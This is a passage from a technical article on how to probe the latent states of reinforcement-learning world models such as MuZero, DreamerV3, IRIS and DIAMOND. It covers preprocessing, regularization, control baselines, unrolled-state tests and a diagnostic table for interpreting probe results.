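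The frames must also go through the same preprocessing as in training. When Singh normalized the pixels correctly, the original authors' LeWM predicted the next latent state with 0.41 times the error of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. With raw pixel values, the same weights had 5.1 times the baseline's error. A probe fitted on states from wrongly preprocessed frames would not test the states the agent uses.

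MuZero's Atari encoder also needs the earlier frames and actions, and Dreamer must process each episode from the start because its memory carries over from step to step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the probe the category probabilities for the stochastic part of DreamerV3's state instead of a random draw, which keeps sampling noise out of the input. Their DreamerV3 states had 1,536 numbers, compared with 512 for TD-MPC2 and 192 for LeWM.

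Challagundla and colleagues offer a shared library for this step, WorldModelLens, with adapters for Dreamer, IRIS, TD-MPC2 and others. They don't list MuZero, so a researcher would have to write an adapter for it.

### Flattening, pooling or probing cell by cell

The simplest way to probe MuZero's 6 by 6 Atari grid is to flatten it into a row of 9,216 numbers. This keeps all the information, but the probe has to learn separately what the ball looks like in each of the 36 cells, which takes many frames.

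Average pooling replaces the grid with the mean of each of its 256 channels over all cells. If a channel is high wherever the ball is, its mean is the same whether the ball is on the left or the right. A linear probe on the pooled state can therefore miss a position that the grid encodes clearly. Pooling is better suited to variables without a location, such as the number of lives. For the ball's horizontal position, the probe can use averages over the rows only, which keeps the six columns and leaves 1,536 numbers.

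A per-cell probe applies the same 256 weights to every cell and predicts whether the ball is there, so each frame supplies 36 training examples. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the 96 by 96 input, and a second probe can predict the ball's offset within the patch. Accuracy is a poor score because a probe that always predicts "no ball" is right 97 per cent of the time.

The flattened state for Go has 92,416 numbers, so a per-cell probe is the natural choice. This classifier takes the 256 numbers at one point and is trained to predict whether the point is empty, holds one of the player's own stones or holds an opponent's stone. Each position supplies 361 examples. The probe assumes that the network encodes a stone at its own point and in the same way everywhere on the board. Convolutional layers encourage that but do not guarantee it, since a deep stack of them can move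 information to neighbouring points. If the per-cell probe fails, a sensible next test is a probe that also takes the neighbouring cells as input.

### Splitting, standardizing and fitting

Each episode should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. In Reacher, the target stays in one place for an entire episode. If the researcher assigns frames to the two sets at random, almost every test frame has dozens of training frames with exactly the same target. A probe can then score well by recognizing the episode from any detail that stays constant within it, without reading the target's position. Anand and colleagues also removed duplicate frames shared by their training and test sets, which matters in Atari because different episodes can begin with identical screens.

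The next step is to standardize each latent number by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training episodes only. The small MuZero in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) already applies min-max normalization to its latent states inside the network, but this does not replace standardization, because one latent number can still vary far less from frame to frame than another.

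The difference matters for ridge regression, the usual linear probe, which minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot s_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Without standardization, a latent number that varies little would need a large weight to have any effect, so the penalty would suppress it even if it was informative. The researcher tries a wide range of values for $\lambda$, picks the best on separate validation episodes, and uses the test episodes only once.

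*Σ-LeWM* (2026) follows most of this procedure on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. It takes 1,800 frames from 300 new episodes, about six per episode, so few frames are near-copies of each other. It splits the episodes 60/20/20 and repeats the split five times, which shows how much a score depends on the split. For LeWM, the $R^2$ for the offset between gripper and cube was 0.775, with a standard deviation of 0.055, so a difference of a few hundredths between two models would mean little.

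For the nonlinear probe, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a small weight penalty and stopped training once the validation error had not improved for 20 rounds. They reported errors in degrees, centimetres and units of speed. The error can be large even when $R^2$ is high, because the typical (root-mean-square) error is the variable's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. In the earlier example of mistimed labels, $R^2$ was 0.97 but the error was 8 pixels, several times the width of the ball.

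### How many frames a linear probe needs

A linear probe with nearly as many weights as training frames can fit those frames almost perfectly, including their noise, and then fail on new ones. For regression without a penalty, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that overfitting adds $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to the test error when $\gamma<1$. Here $\gamma$ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training frames, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the part of the variable that no linear probe could predict.

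Now suppose that the researcher shuffles the labels, so that each frame gets the true value from another frame. The labels are then pure noise, $\sigma^2$ is their entire variance, and

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)}{\sigma^2}=-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the simplest case for $\gamma>1$, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the result is $-1/(\gamma-1)$. The table gives the values of these formulas for 8,000 training frames. Its last column is for a variable that a linear probe with unlimited data would predict with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

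| Probe input | Numbers per state | $R^2$, shuffled labels | $R^2$, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 192 | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| MuZero in Atari, pooled | 256 | −0.03 | 0.95 |
| TD-MPC2 | 512 | −0.07 | 0.95 |
| DreamerV3, as above | 1,536 | −0.24 | 0.94 |
| MuZero in Atari, flattened | 9,216 | −6.6 | 0.50 |
| MuZero in Go, flattened | 92,416 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

The flattened Atari grid does badly because it has 9,216 numbers, close to the number of frames (8,000), and the error peaks where the two counts are equal. Near the peak, more data can make the score worse. The shuffled score for this grid would be −1.2 with 5,000 frames and about −42 with 9,000. The figures for the last two rows are only a rough guide because real latent numbers are correlated.

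Ten frames per latent number, or about 92,000 frames for this grid, would limit the extra error to about 11 per cent. A well-chosen penalty can also reduce the error and needs fewer frames. Hastie and colleagues show that, with enough data, choosing the penalty by cross-validation works as well as knowing the best value in advance. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that, for a linear problem with uncorrelated inputs, more data never hurts once the penalty is optimal.

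The amount of data also affects comparisons between models. *PhyLatent* (2026) uses ridge probes with a fixed penalty to compare LeWM with a variant trained partly on physical quantities. With 1 per cent of the training frames (at most 84), LeWM's $R^2$ was 0.27 and the variant's was 0.61. With all the frames, the scores were 0.74 and 0.87, so the gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.13. Singh also saw a gap shrink between two LeWM encoders, which scored 0.992 to 0.997 and 0.931 to 0.953 in the training logs. When Singh corrected their stored averages and probed both on the same 4,000 frames, the scores differed by 0.0006. Singh attributes the larger gap in the logs to their much smaller samples, for which the ridge penalty was too strong.

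### Controls

One baseline for a probe is a **constant guess**. In regression, always predicting the mean gives an $R^2$ of 0. The equivalent for classifiers is always predicting the most common class, which scored an average F1 of 0.14 in Anand and colleagues' Atari tests. By default, scikit-learn's *r2_score* can hide a failure by returning 1.0 when the variable never changes in the test data and the probe predicts that constant exactly.

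**Shuffling the labels** before fitting shows how the probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the latent states. The score should be close to 0. A clearly positive score suggests a leak between training and test data, and a clearly negative one suggests overfitting. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a permutation test, which WorldModelLens includes. If none of 99 shuffled fits matches or exceeds the real score, the $p$-value is 0.01.

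Another useful control is to swap whole label sequences between episodes. The score in Breakout rises during an episode, so a probe can predict it fairly well from a latent state that encodes only elapsed time. Swapping sequences preserves this trend, which shuffling individual frames would destroy, so the probe's performance on the swapped labels shows how much of the original result the trend explains.

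Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use shuffled labels differently, to train a control probe that takes the true physical state as input. Because its targets are shuffled, the control can do little better than a constant guess. They express each model's error as a percentage of the control's. For example, if a pole's angle is spread evenly around the circle, a constant guess is wrong by 90 degrees on average, so an error of 5 per cent is about 4.5 degrees. This makes errors on different variables comparable, but it does not show whether a probe overfits a latent state with 1,536 numbers, because the control never takes that state as input.

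If a probe does equally well on a trained agent and an untrained copy of it, the result is not evidence that training put the variable in the latent state. Random convolutional layers preserve much of the image, so a probe can do well without any training of the network. Probes on Anand and colleagues' untrained encoder reached an average F1 of 0.44, slightly above the 0.40 for a trained variational autoencoder. In Freeway, the untrained encoder scored 0.50 and the autoencoder 0.01. The untrained copy needs the same architecture and preprocessing as the agent, and it is better to test copies with several random seeds than just one.

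A probe on raw pixels shows what was easy to read before any network processed the input. It should receive the same history as the agent, because a single frame does not reveal velocity. In Guei and colleagues' Atari set-up, that history is eight frames with their action planes, or 294,912 numbers, and a linear probe on so many inputs depends heavily on its regularization penalty. Training a whole encoder on the labels gives an upper reference point, which was 0.82 in Anand and colleagues' tests.

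### Gaps between linear and nonlinear probes

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls an encoding entangled when a nonlinear probe decodes it well and a linear one does not. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider produced such an encoding by passing the true state of a cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. A linear probe did poorly on the result, while a nonlinear one recovered the state perfectly.

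But a gap between the linear and nonlinear probes can also arise because the linear probe overfitted, or because the nonlinear probe computed the variable itself. A nonlinear probe therefore needs nonlinear controls. Given enough data, a neural network can find a ball in raw pixels, so its success on a latent state means little unless the same kind of network does worse on the pixels.

A small gap in $R^2$ can also correspond to a large difference in error. On Singh's LeWM, ridge regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.9977 for position and a neural network reached 0.9994, which means the network's typical error was about half as large.

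A good linear probe score also doesn't mean that the representation is good for planning. *FlexiWorld* (2026) describes its ridge probes as measuring only the information that ridge regression can recover. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four versions of LeWM had probe scores of 0.89 or 0.90 for the state of a block-pushing task, but their success rates ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

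### Reading the results for IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two Atari world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, with most of these controls. IRIS compresses each 64 by 64 image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion, removing noise step by step. Both learn to predict images, so the results are more relevant to Dreamer than to MuZero.

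Zhang took 10,000 frames per game and read the true values from the Atari's memory. For every layer and variable, Zhang fitted a ridge probe with the penalty fixed at 1.0 and a neural network with two hidden layers, and scored both by five-fold cross-validation: fit on four fifths of the frames, test on the rest, and rotate. The best layers for Breakout gave these values of $R^2$:

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
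|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The two right-hand columns are the least informative, even though their results look the most impressive. A probe can recover the paddle and the score almost perfectly from raw pixels, so these results do not show that either model did more than pass on the image for these variables.

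For the remaining variable, the ball, an $R^2$ of 0.85 means a typical error of 18 pixels, and 0.91 means 14, if the ball's horizontal position is spread evenly over 160 columns. IRIS therefore encodes roughly where the ball is, but a linear probe cannot locate it precisely. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear and nonlinear probes for the ball scored 0.97 and 0.995 on IRIS, and 0.98 and 0.99 on DIAMOND.

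In a negative control with shuffled labels, a well-regularized probe should score about 0, because the penalty can shrink the weights until the probe predicts the mean. Zhang's probe scored about −0.5. By the formula above, a probe without a penalty would score that if it had one input for every three training frames, or roughly 2,700 inputs for 8,000 frames. The penalty of 1.0 was probably too weak to matter. For standardized inputs, the squares of each input sum to 8,000 over the training frames, and in the usual form of ridge regression the penalty adds only 1 to that sum.

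The untrained network's scores suggest the same problem. They lie between −1.14 and −1.22 for four very different variables, as expected if the probe was fitting noise each time. Even the paddle scored −1.14, although it is easy to read from the pixels and random layers usually preserve such things. This control therefore shows little about what the untrained architecture preserves.

The raw-pixel score for the ball is no more reliable. The pixels contain the ball, and in open space a linear probe could read its position by giving each pixel a weight equal to its column number. But the ball is about one pixel wide at this resolution, so 8,000 frames give only about two visits to each of the 4,096 pixels, too few to learn the weights reliably. The score of −1.31 shows that this probe failed, and a better penalty would have raised the score to about 0 or higher.

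Zhang concludes that both models "dramatically outperform baselines", but the size of that advantage is unknown for the ball. With a tuned penalty, the gap between IRIS and raw pixels could be at most about 0.85 and might be much smaller, whereas the table seems to show a gap of more than 2.

Overfitting lowers scores on new data, so the weak penalty cannot explain IRIS's high linear score of 0.85 and, if anything, makes it too low. A shuffled score of −0.51 implies that overfitting multiplied the error by about 1.5. If the same factor applies to the IRIS probe, the unexplained share of the variance falls from 0.15 to 0.10, and the linear score rises to about 0.90, close to the neural network's 0.91. That would support Zhang's view that IRIS encodes the ball's horizontal position approximately linearly. The 0.85 could also be too high, because Zhang does not say whether the folds kept whole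 episodes together.

In IRIS, a probe on the image encoder alone scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85, so most of the information the probe recovers is present before the model predicts anything.

In DIAMOND, the linear score depends heavily on the layer. It is as low as −1.45 in the early stages, rises to 0.81 at the bottleneck in the middle of the network, and drops to −0.27 in a later stage where the nonlinear probe reaches 0.91. The early stages must also contain information about the ball, since the information at the bottleneck has to pass through them. The table's gap of 0.10 between DIAMOND's linear and nonlinear probes compares two different layers, and the gap at the bottleneck is only 0.04.

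Zhang then shifted IRIS's internal states along the directions the probes had found, to test whether the model uses them. Settling the comparison with raw pixels would take much less work. One could use the same 10,000 frames, keep each episode within a single fold, choose the penalty separately for each input, and apply the neural-network probe to the pixels as well.

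## Comparing encoded states with unrolled states

The dynamics network can be wrong even when every probe on the encoded states is perfect. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this on a cart-pole task where the planner used the real simulator as its model. They added noise to the simulator's transitions but not to the state, so a probe on that state kept an $R^2$ of 1 at every noise level. The reward still fell because the planner chose actions from wrong predictions. To detect such errors, researchers have to probe unrolled states as well.

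### Running the test

Suppose the researcher encodes a Pong screen at step 100 and gives the dynamics network the recorded actions from steps 100 to 104. The result, $s_{105}^{(5)}$, is a prediction of step 105, so the probe's target is the ball's true position at step 105. Repeating this for many steps and unroll lengths gives a curve:

1. Choose target steps $u$ in held-out episodes, each at least 20 steps after the episode begins.
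2. For every $k$ from 0 to 20, encode the observation at step $u-k$ and apply the dynamics network $k$ times, using the recorded actions $a_{u-k},\dots,a_{u-1}$.
3. Pair the unrolled state $s_u^{(k)}$ with the true value $y_u$.
4. Plot the probe's $R^2$ and its error in pixels or degrees against $k$, and mark the training unroll length $K$.

Starting each unroll $k$ steps before a fixed target step keeps the true values the same at every $k$. If the researcher fixes the starting step instead, the variable's variance can change with $k$, which can change $R^2$. For example, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's episodes begin almost at rest, so velocities vary little over the first few steps.

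The curve should extend well past $K$, because the agents use their models over longer horizons than the ones they were trained on. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with $K=5$, but its search trees reached an average depth of 15 with 50 simulations in Pong or 400 in Go. Dreamer trains its prior only one step beyond the last posterior, while its policy learns from imagined sequences of about 15 steps. Errors may also grow before $K$. He and colleagues used $K=10$ in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and $K=5$ in Breakout, and MuZero's value errors increased with the horizon even within those limits.

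The step at which unrolling starts can also affect the result. In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained a recurrent network to predict the game Flappy Bird, then replaced the real observations with the network's own predictions. Adding a probe's error to the training loss reduced drift when the switch came at step 10 or 60, between pipes, but not near step 35, when the bird was passing through a pair of pipes. A test with a single starting step could have shown either a benefit or none, so it is better to use many starting steps and to plot difficult phases of the game separately.

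The dynamics network makes larger errors on actions that MuZero's policy would rarely choose, so testing it only on recorded actions underestimates its errors during search. Because the search tree also contains actions that the agent rejects, a second curve should use alternative actions, with true values obtained by running them in the emulator.

### What an unrolled state can contain

MuZero's unrolled state is a fixed function of the starting state and the actions. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, computation on a signal cannot add information about anything else:

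$$I\big(y_{t+k};\,s_{t+k}^{(k)}\big)\le I\big(y_{t+k};\,s_t,a_t,\dots,a_{t+k-1}\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the encoder keeps the ball's position but drops its direction, the dynamics network cannot recover the direction unless the actions reveal it. Dreamer's random samples from the prior do not help, because they contain no new information from the environment.

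The inequality places no such limit on a probe's score. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They define usable information relative to a set of permitted predictors, and computation can increase it. For linear predictors, it amounts to $R^2$ multiplied by the variable's variance.

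A linear probe can predict a ball's final position better from the unrolled state than from the starting state if the ball may bounce off a wall. Suppose the ball starts 10 pixels from the wall and travels a distance $d$, first towards the wall and then back if it reaches it, so that it ends $|10-d|$ pixels away. If $d$ is spread evenly between 0 and 20, this final distance is uncorrelated with $d$, because it falls over the first half of the range and rises equally over the second. A linear probe on the starting state therefore has an $R^2$ of 0, even if that state contains the ball's speed exactly. If the dynamics network has learned to model the bounce, a linear probe on the unrolled state can reach an $R^2$ of 1. Such a rise is good evidence that the network has computed something about the game.

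### Chance and revealing actions

In a game with random events, even a perfect model cannot predict every outcome. The highest possible $R^2$ is one minus the share of the variable's variance that remains when the starting state and actions are known. To estimate this ceiling, a researcher can restore a saved emulator state, repeat the same actions with different random seeds, and use the average outcome as the prediction. An unrolled state that reaches the ceiling contains all the predictable information about the variable, even if its $R^2$ is low.

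Recorded actions can also raise a score above what the model could have predicted, because the agent chose the later actions after seeing what happened. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game called FuzzyBear. An agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away.

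Suppose the recorded agent hugged 90 per cent of the teddies and 10 per cent of the grizzlies, so that nine in ten recorded hugs involved a teddy. A model that receives the actions but not the encounter will learn to predict a reward of $0.9\times1-0.1\times0.5=0.85$ for entering the forest and hugging, although hugging whatever appears earns only 0.25 on average. A probe on the unrolled state after the hug could identify the bear correctly 90 per cent of the time, even though nothing at the start of the game determined which bear would appear.

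Rezende and colleagues name MuZero as a model of this type. The error also harms planning. If the agent can earn 0.6 by staying at home, a planner using this model will still choose the forest, where the best behaviour earns only 0.5. A similar error can occur in Pong without any chance events. A good player moves its paddle towards the ball, so the recorded actions reveal the ball's path even if the encoder dropped the ball's direction.

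A probe given only the recorded actions measures how much they reveal about the environment variables. Random actions remove this leak because they don't depend on what is on the screen, but the probe's score may then fall just because such actions are unfamiliar to the model.

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) explains that Stochastic MuZero first predicts an afterstate from the action, then a distribution over chance outcomes. In 2048, the afterstate represents the board after the tiles have slid but before a new tile appears, so probes on it should target the slid tiles. To continue the unroll, the researcher should draw the chance outcome from the model's own distribution, because an outcome computed from the real next board would reveal the new tile.

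### Reused and refitted probes

A reused probe, fitted on encoded states and applied unchanged to unrolled ones, tests whether the dynamics network keeps a variable in the same form. A probe refitted at each unroll depth $k$ tests whether the variable is recoverable at all. The refitted probe must be trained on episodes unrolled to the same $k$, with the same split between training and test episodes as the reused probe.

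Consider a latent state with two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The true variable is $y=z_1$, so the probe for encoded states simply reads the first coordinate. The dynamics network predicts everything correctly except that it turns the state by an extra 10 degrees at each step. After $k$ steps the extra angle is $\theta=10k°$, and the first coordinate of the unrolled state is

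$$\hat y=z_1\cos\theta-z_2\sin\theta .$$

The reused probe takes this as its prediction. Its mean squared error is $(1-\cos\theta)^2+\sin^2\theta=2-2\cos\theta$, and because $y$ has variance 1,

$$R^2=1-(2-2\cos\theta)=2\cos(10k°)-1 .$$

The second coordinate of the unrolled state is $z_1\sin\theta+z_2\cos\theta$. A refitted probe can recover $z_1$ exactly by weighting the first coordinate by $\cos\theta$ and the second by $\sin\theta$, so its $R^2$ is 1 at every $k$.

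Now suppose that the network does not turn the state but gradually overwrites it with unrelated material. The first coordinate keeps a correlation $\rho$ with $y$ and a variance of 1, and the second contains nothing about $y$. The reused probe scores $2\rho-1$, as any prediction does when it has the same mean and variance as the truth. The refitted probe can shrink its prediction towards the mean, which raises the score to $\rho^2$ but cannot restore what is gone. If $\rho$ happens to equal $\cos(10k°)$, the two faults give identical results for the reused probe:

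| Unrolled steps | Reused probe, either fault | Refitted probe, rotation | Refitted probe, information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The states of trained MuZero agents drift in this way. *Visualizing MuZero Models* studied a small MuZero on Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The encoded and unrolled states for the same moments moved through separate regions of the latent space, and this happened again in repeated experiments. MuZero's loss does not require them to coincide. But the agents still solved the task when they received a real observation only once every ten steps, although their training unrolls were three steps long. Their unrolled states must have contained enough information to choose good actions, even though a probe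 fitted on encoded states might well have failed on them.

If a probe trained on encoded states also succeeds on predicted states, that result is convincing on its own. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trained a decoder on the encoded states of a frozen world model, LeWM, and then applied it to predicted states. The decoded images were only moderately less accurate, so the paper reasonably concludes that a complete loss of visual information was unlikely to explain the agent's failures. A poor result would have been ambiguous, because the decoder had never been trained on predicted states.

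*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) checked for this problem by comparing such a decoder's errors with the distance between predicted and encoded states. On a block-pushing task, the two correlated at 0.85 across fifteen checkpoints but at only 0.01 across individual transitions. A latent state can move a long way in directions that don't affect the decoder's output, so this distance cannot replace a refitted probe.

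How much refitting helps depends on how far the states have drifted. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) trained a model's decoder on unrolled states and compared this with ordinary training on posterior states. At a drift of 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between unrelated states, the new decoder had an error of 0.28, against 0.38 for the ordinary one. At 0.4, the errors were 0.47 and 0.52. The new training also changed the latent states themselves, so better decoding does not explain all of the gain. In both models, long unrolls ended up almost as far from the correct state as an unrelated state would be.

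Real drift is also unlikely to be a pure rotation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) studied a different kind of drift, the change in a network's activations as training continued. A fitted affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases, but rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. A refitted linear probe corrects for any invertible affine map, including stretching and shearing. If the drift is nonlinear, a nonlinear probe may be necessary.

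As an intermediate test, a researcher can fit an affine map from unrolled states to the encoded states for the same moments, without using any true values, and then apply the original probe to the mapped states. If this restores the score, the unrolled states contained the variable but represented it differently from the encoded states, in a way that an affine map can correct.

A refitted probe's success is also ambiguous, because the probe may be making the prediction instead of the dynamics network. For example, if the network returns the starting state unchanged, and that state contains a ball's height $y_t$ and velocity $v_t$, a linear probe refitted for $k=5$ can learn to compute $y_t+5v_t$. This is perfectly accurate as long as the ball moves in a straight line. The reused probe would reveal the problem, because it would still return $y_t$ instead of the height five steps later.

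### Baselines for the curve

The simplest baseline, persistence, predicts that the variable keeps its starting value, $\hat y_{t+k}=y_t$. If the variable's mean and variance stay the same over time, the baseline's $R^2$ is $2\rho_k-1$, where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between the variable's values $k$ steps apart. For a ball that moves 8 pixels per step, ignoring bounces, persistence has an $R^2$ of 0.97 after one step, the same as the mistimed labels, and about 0.25 after five steps. A probe score of 0.97 at $k=1$ is therefore not evidence that the model predicts the ball's motion. For slow variables such as the blocks in Breakout, the $R^2$ of persistence can stay near 1 over the whole curve.

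Persistence is an even stronger baseline when consecutive inputs overlap. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) trained a transition model on successive windows of eight frames, each starting two frames after the last. Consecutive windows share six frames, so copying the first window's representation already gives a good prediction of the second's. The paper plots its unrolled errors beside a no-op baseline. The overlap is greater for MuZero's Atari encoder, where 31 of the 32 input frames carry over from one step to the next.

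Dividing each error by the persistence error at the same $k$ helps when comparing models. *JEPA-x* (2026) does this for errors measured directly in latent space, where some models spread their states further apart than others. One deliberately mistrained model had a raw error of 8.41, against 4.43 for an ordinary one. Their persistence errors, from copying the starting state, were 15.51 and about 12, which gives ratios of 0.54 and about 0.37. The mistrained model still did worse after the division, but the gap was smaller.

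A stronger baseline is a small network that predicts $y_{t+k}$ from the positions and velocities decoded from $s_t$, together with the recorded actions. It shows how well a simple predictor can do without the agent's dynamics network. In Pong, it should do well on the player's paddle, whose movement follows from the actions, and less well on a ball that is about to bounce.

Running the same predictor from the true starting variables helps locate the source of the error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a network of this kind to predict the next true state, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. If predictions from the true variables remain accurate while those from the decoded variables deteriorate, small errors in the encoded state are growing over time. An error of half a pixel per frame in the ball's speed puts its predicted position off by 10 pixels after five steps of four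 frames, and by 30 after fifteen. On the 160-pixel screen, those errors correspond to an $R^2$ of 0.95 and 0.58. In another of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's simulations, the dynamics were exact and only the encoder was noisy, yet the unrolled and encoded states diverged.

It is also worth asking whether the unrolled state adds anything to this baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, fit one probe on the baseline $B$ alone and another on the baseline and the representation together. Applied here, the gain is

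$$\Delta_k=R^2\big(B,\,s_{t+k}^{(k)}\big)-R^2(B).$$

Suppose the decoded variables predict straight-line motion, and the unrolled state encodes only how far bounces have shifted the ball from that line. The unrolled state alone would score worse than the baseline, but adding it to the baseline would improve the prediction. Hewitt and colleagues found a comparable effect in the language model RoBERTa. Information about a word's part of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information not already supplied by the word's identity persisted.

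The last comparison applies the ordinary probe to the state that the encoder computes from the real observation at $t+k$. If this score is low, a low score on the unrolled state is not evidence of a fault in the dynamics network. If it is high, the gap between the two scores reflects errors that have arisen since time $t$. The encoded state's score is not a strict upper limit. For example, a TD-MPC2 encoder that receives three frames may miss an object that has just disappeared, while a state unrolled from an earlier moment still contains it. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) makes a similar comparison directly between the latent states, without a probe.

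A further control from *JEPA-x* is to freeze the encoder and replace the original dynamics network with a new one trained from scratch. If the new network predicts the variable well and the original does not, the encoded states contained enough information and the original network did not use it.

### Dreamer's sampled futures

Dreamer's unrolled states depend on random draws from the prior, so the same starting state and actions can lead to many different latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider computed the posterior once, copied it 500 times, and replayed the same recorded actions from each copy with independent draws at every step. They then averaged the 500 latent states at each $k$.

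Scoring a single draw from Dreamer's prior, instead of the average of many draws, can make a perfectly calibrated model look as if it is losing information. Suppose that the starting state and actions determine 80 per cent of a variable's variance, and that the prior matches the true distribution of outcomes. The average of many draws then predicts the variable with an $R^2$ of 0.8. A single draw adds random error with the same variance as the real uncertainty, so the unexplained share doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and $R^2$ drops to 0.6. Refitting a linear probe to the drawn values raises $R^2$ only to $0.8^2=0.64$.

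Averaging the predictions can also hide distinct possible outcomes. If a ball is equally likely to go 10 pixels up or 10 pixels down, the average prediction is 0, where the ball never goes. That gives an $R^2$ of 0, compared with −1 for a single draw. Researchers have to look at the spread of the individual predictions to find out whether Dreamer has represented both possibilities. Averaging the latent states before probing gives the same result as averaging the predictions if the probe is linear, but not if it is nonlinear, so it is safer to probe each draw and then average.

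Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also report the best match among the 500 draws, but only as an oracle, because choosing it requires knowing what really happened. With enough varied draws, even a model that guesses blindly will produce a good match.

Probing only the deterministic part $d_{t+k}$ does not remove all the randomness. At $k=1$, it depends on the starting posterior and the action, with no draw from the prior. From $k=2$ onwards, it also depends on earlier draws from the prior, which the recurrent network has taken as input. A fully deterministic unroll feeds back a fixed choice at each step, such as the most probable category, instead of a draw, but it follows only one possible future.

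Separate probes of the deterministic and stochastic parts are still useful. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) trained a model like DreamerV3's on slowly changing variables mixed with a strong distraction. A prediction head with access to both parts could obtain the variables from the deterministic part while the distraction occupied the stochastic part. A probe on the combined state would find the variables without showing which part contained them.

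Dreamer's loss also allows some real forgetting. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, the floor of 1 nat applies to the mismatch summed over all the categorical variables. If the prior gives equal probability to a ball going up or down and the posterior is certain, the mismatch is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. When everything else on the screen is predictable, the total mismatch is below the floor, so the loss terms for it do not train Dreamer to predict which way the ball will go.

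### From patterns to diagnoses

The table assumes that the probes have passed the usual controls. "Falls" means that the score drops as $k$ grows.

| Encoded state at $t+k$ | Reused probe | Refitted probe | Further evidence | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A probe on the input does well | The encoder drops the variable or stores it in a form the probe cannot extract |
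| High | High | High | Both beat persistence and the starting-variables baseline | The dynamics network updates the variable and keeps its form |
| High | High | High | Persistence does equally well | The variable changes too slowly for the test to be informative |
| High | Falls | High | An affine map to the encoded states restores the reused probe | The variable survives, but its coordinates drift |
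| High | Falls with persistence | High | The starting variables and actions do equally well | The network may be copying the old state while the probe does the predicting |
| High | Falls | Falls | Predictions from the decoded starting variables stay accurate | The dynamics network loses the variable |
| High | Falls | Falls | Only predictions from the true starting variables stay accurate | Small encoder errors grow during the unroll |
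| High | Falls | Falls | Repeated emulator runs diverge just as much | The game is unpredictable, and the model may be as good as possible |
| High | High up to $K$, then falls | High up to $K$, then falls | The drop moves when $K$ changes | The network has not learned to unroll beyond its training length |
| High | Above the chance ceiling | Above the chance ceiling | The actions alone predict the variable | The recorded actions reveal what the agent later saw |
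| High | Low for one draw, higher for the mean | Low for one draw, higher for the mean | Individual draws spread over several outcomes | Dreamer represents an uncertain future |

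## What has been recovered from MuZero and EfficientZero in games

Most of the direct evidence on MuZero and EfficientZero is visual, either plots of latent states or images decoded from them. Scores for named variables are rare, and the only ones found for MuZero come from a card game. The pictures still support some conclusions, especially where the decoder could not influence the agent.

### Mountain Car: two variables in four numbers

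Mountain Car's state consists of only the car's position and velocity, so one can pass a grid spanning all states through a trained encoder and plot where each point lands. The small MuZero in *Visualizing MuZero Models* encodes each state in four numbers (eight in a second version). The plots reduce the four dimensions to three with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

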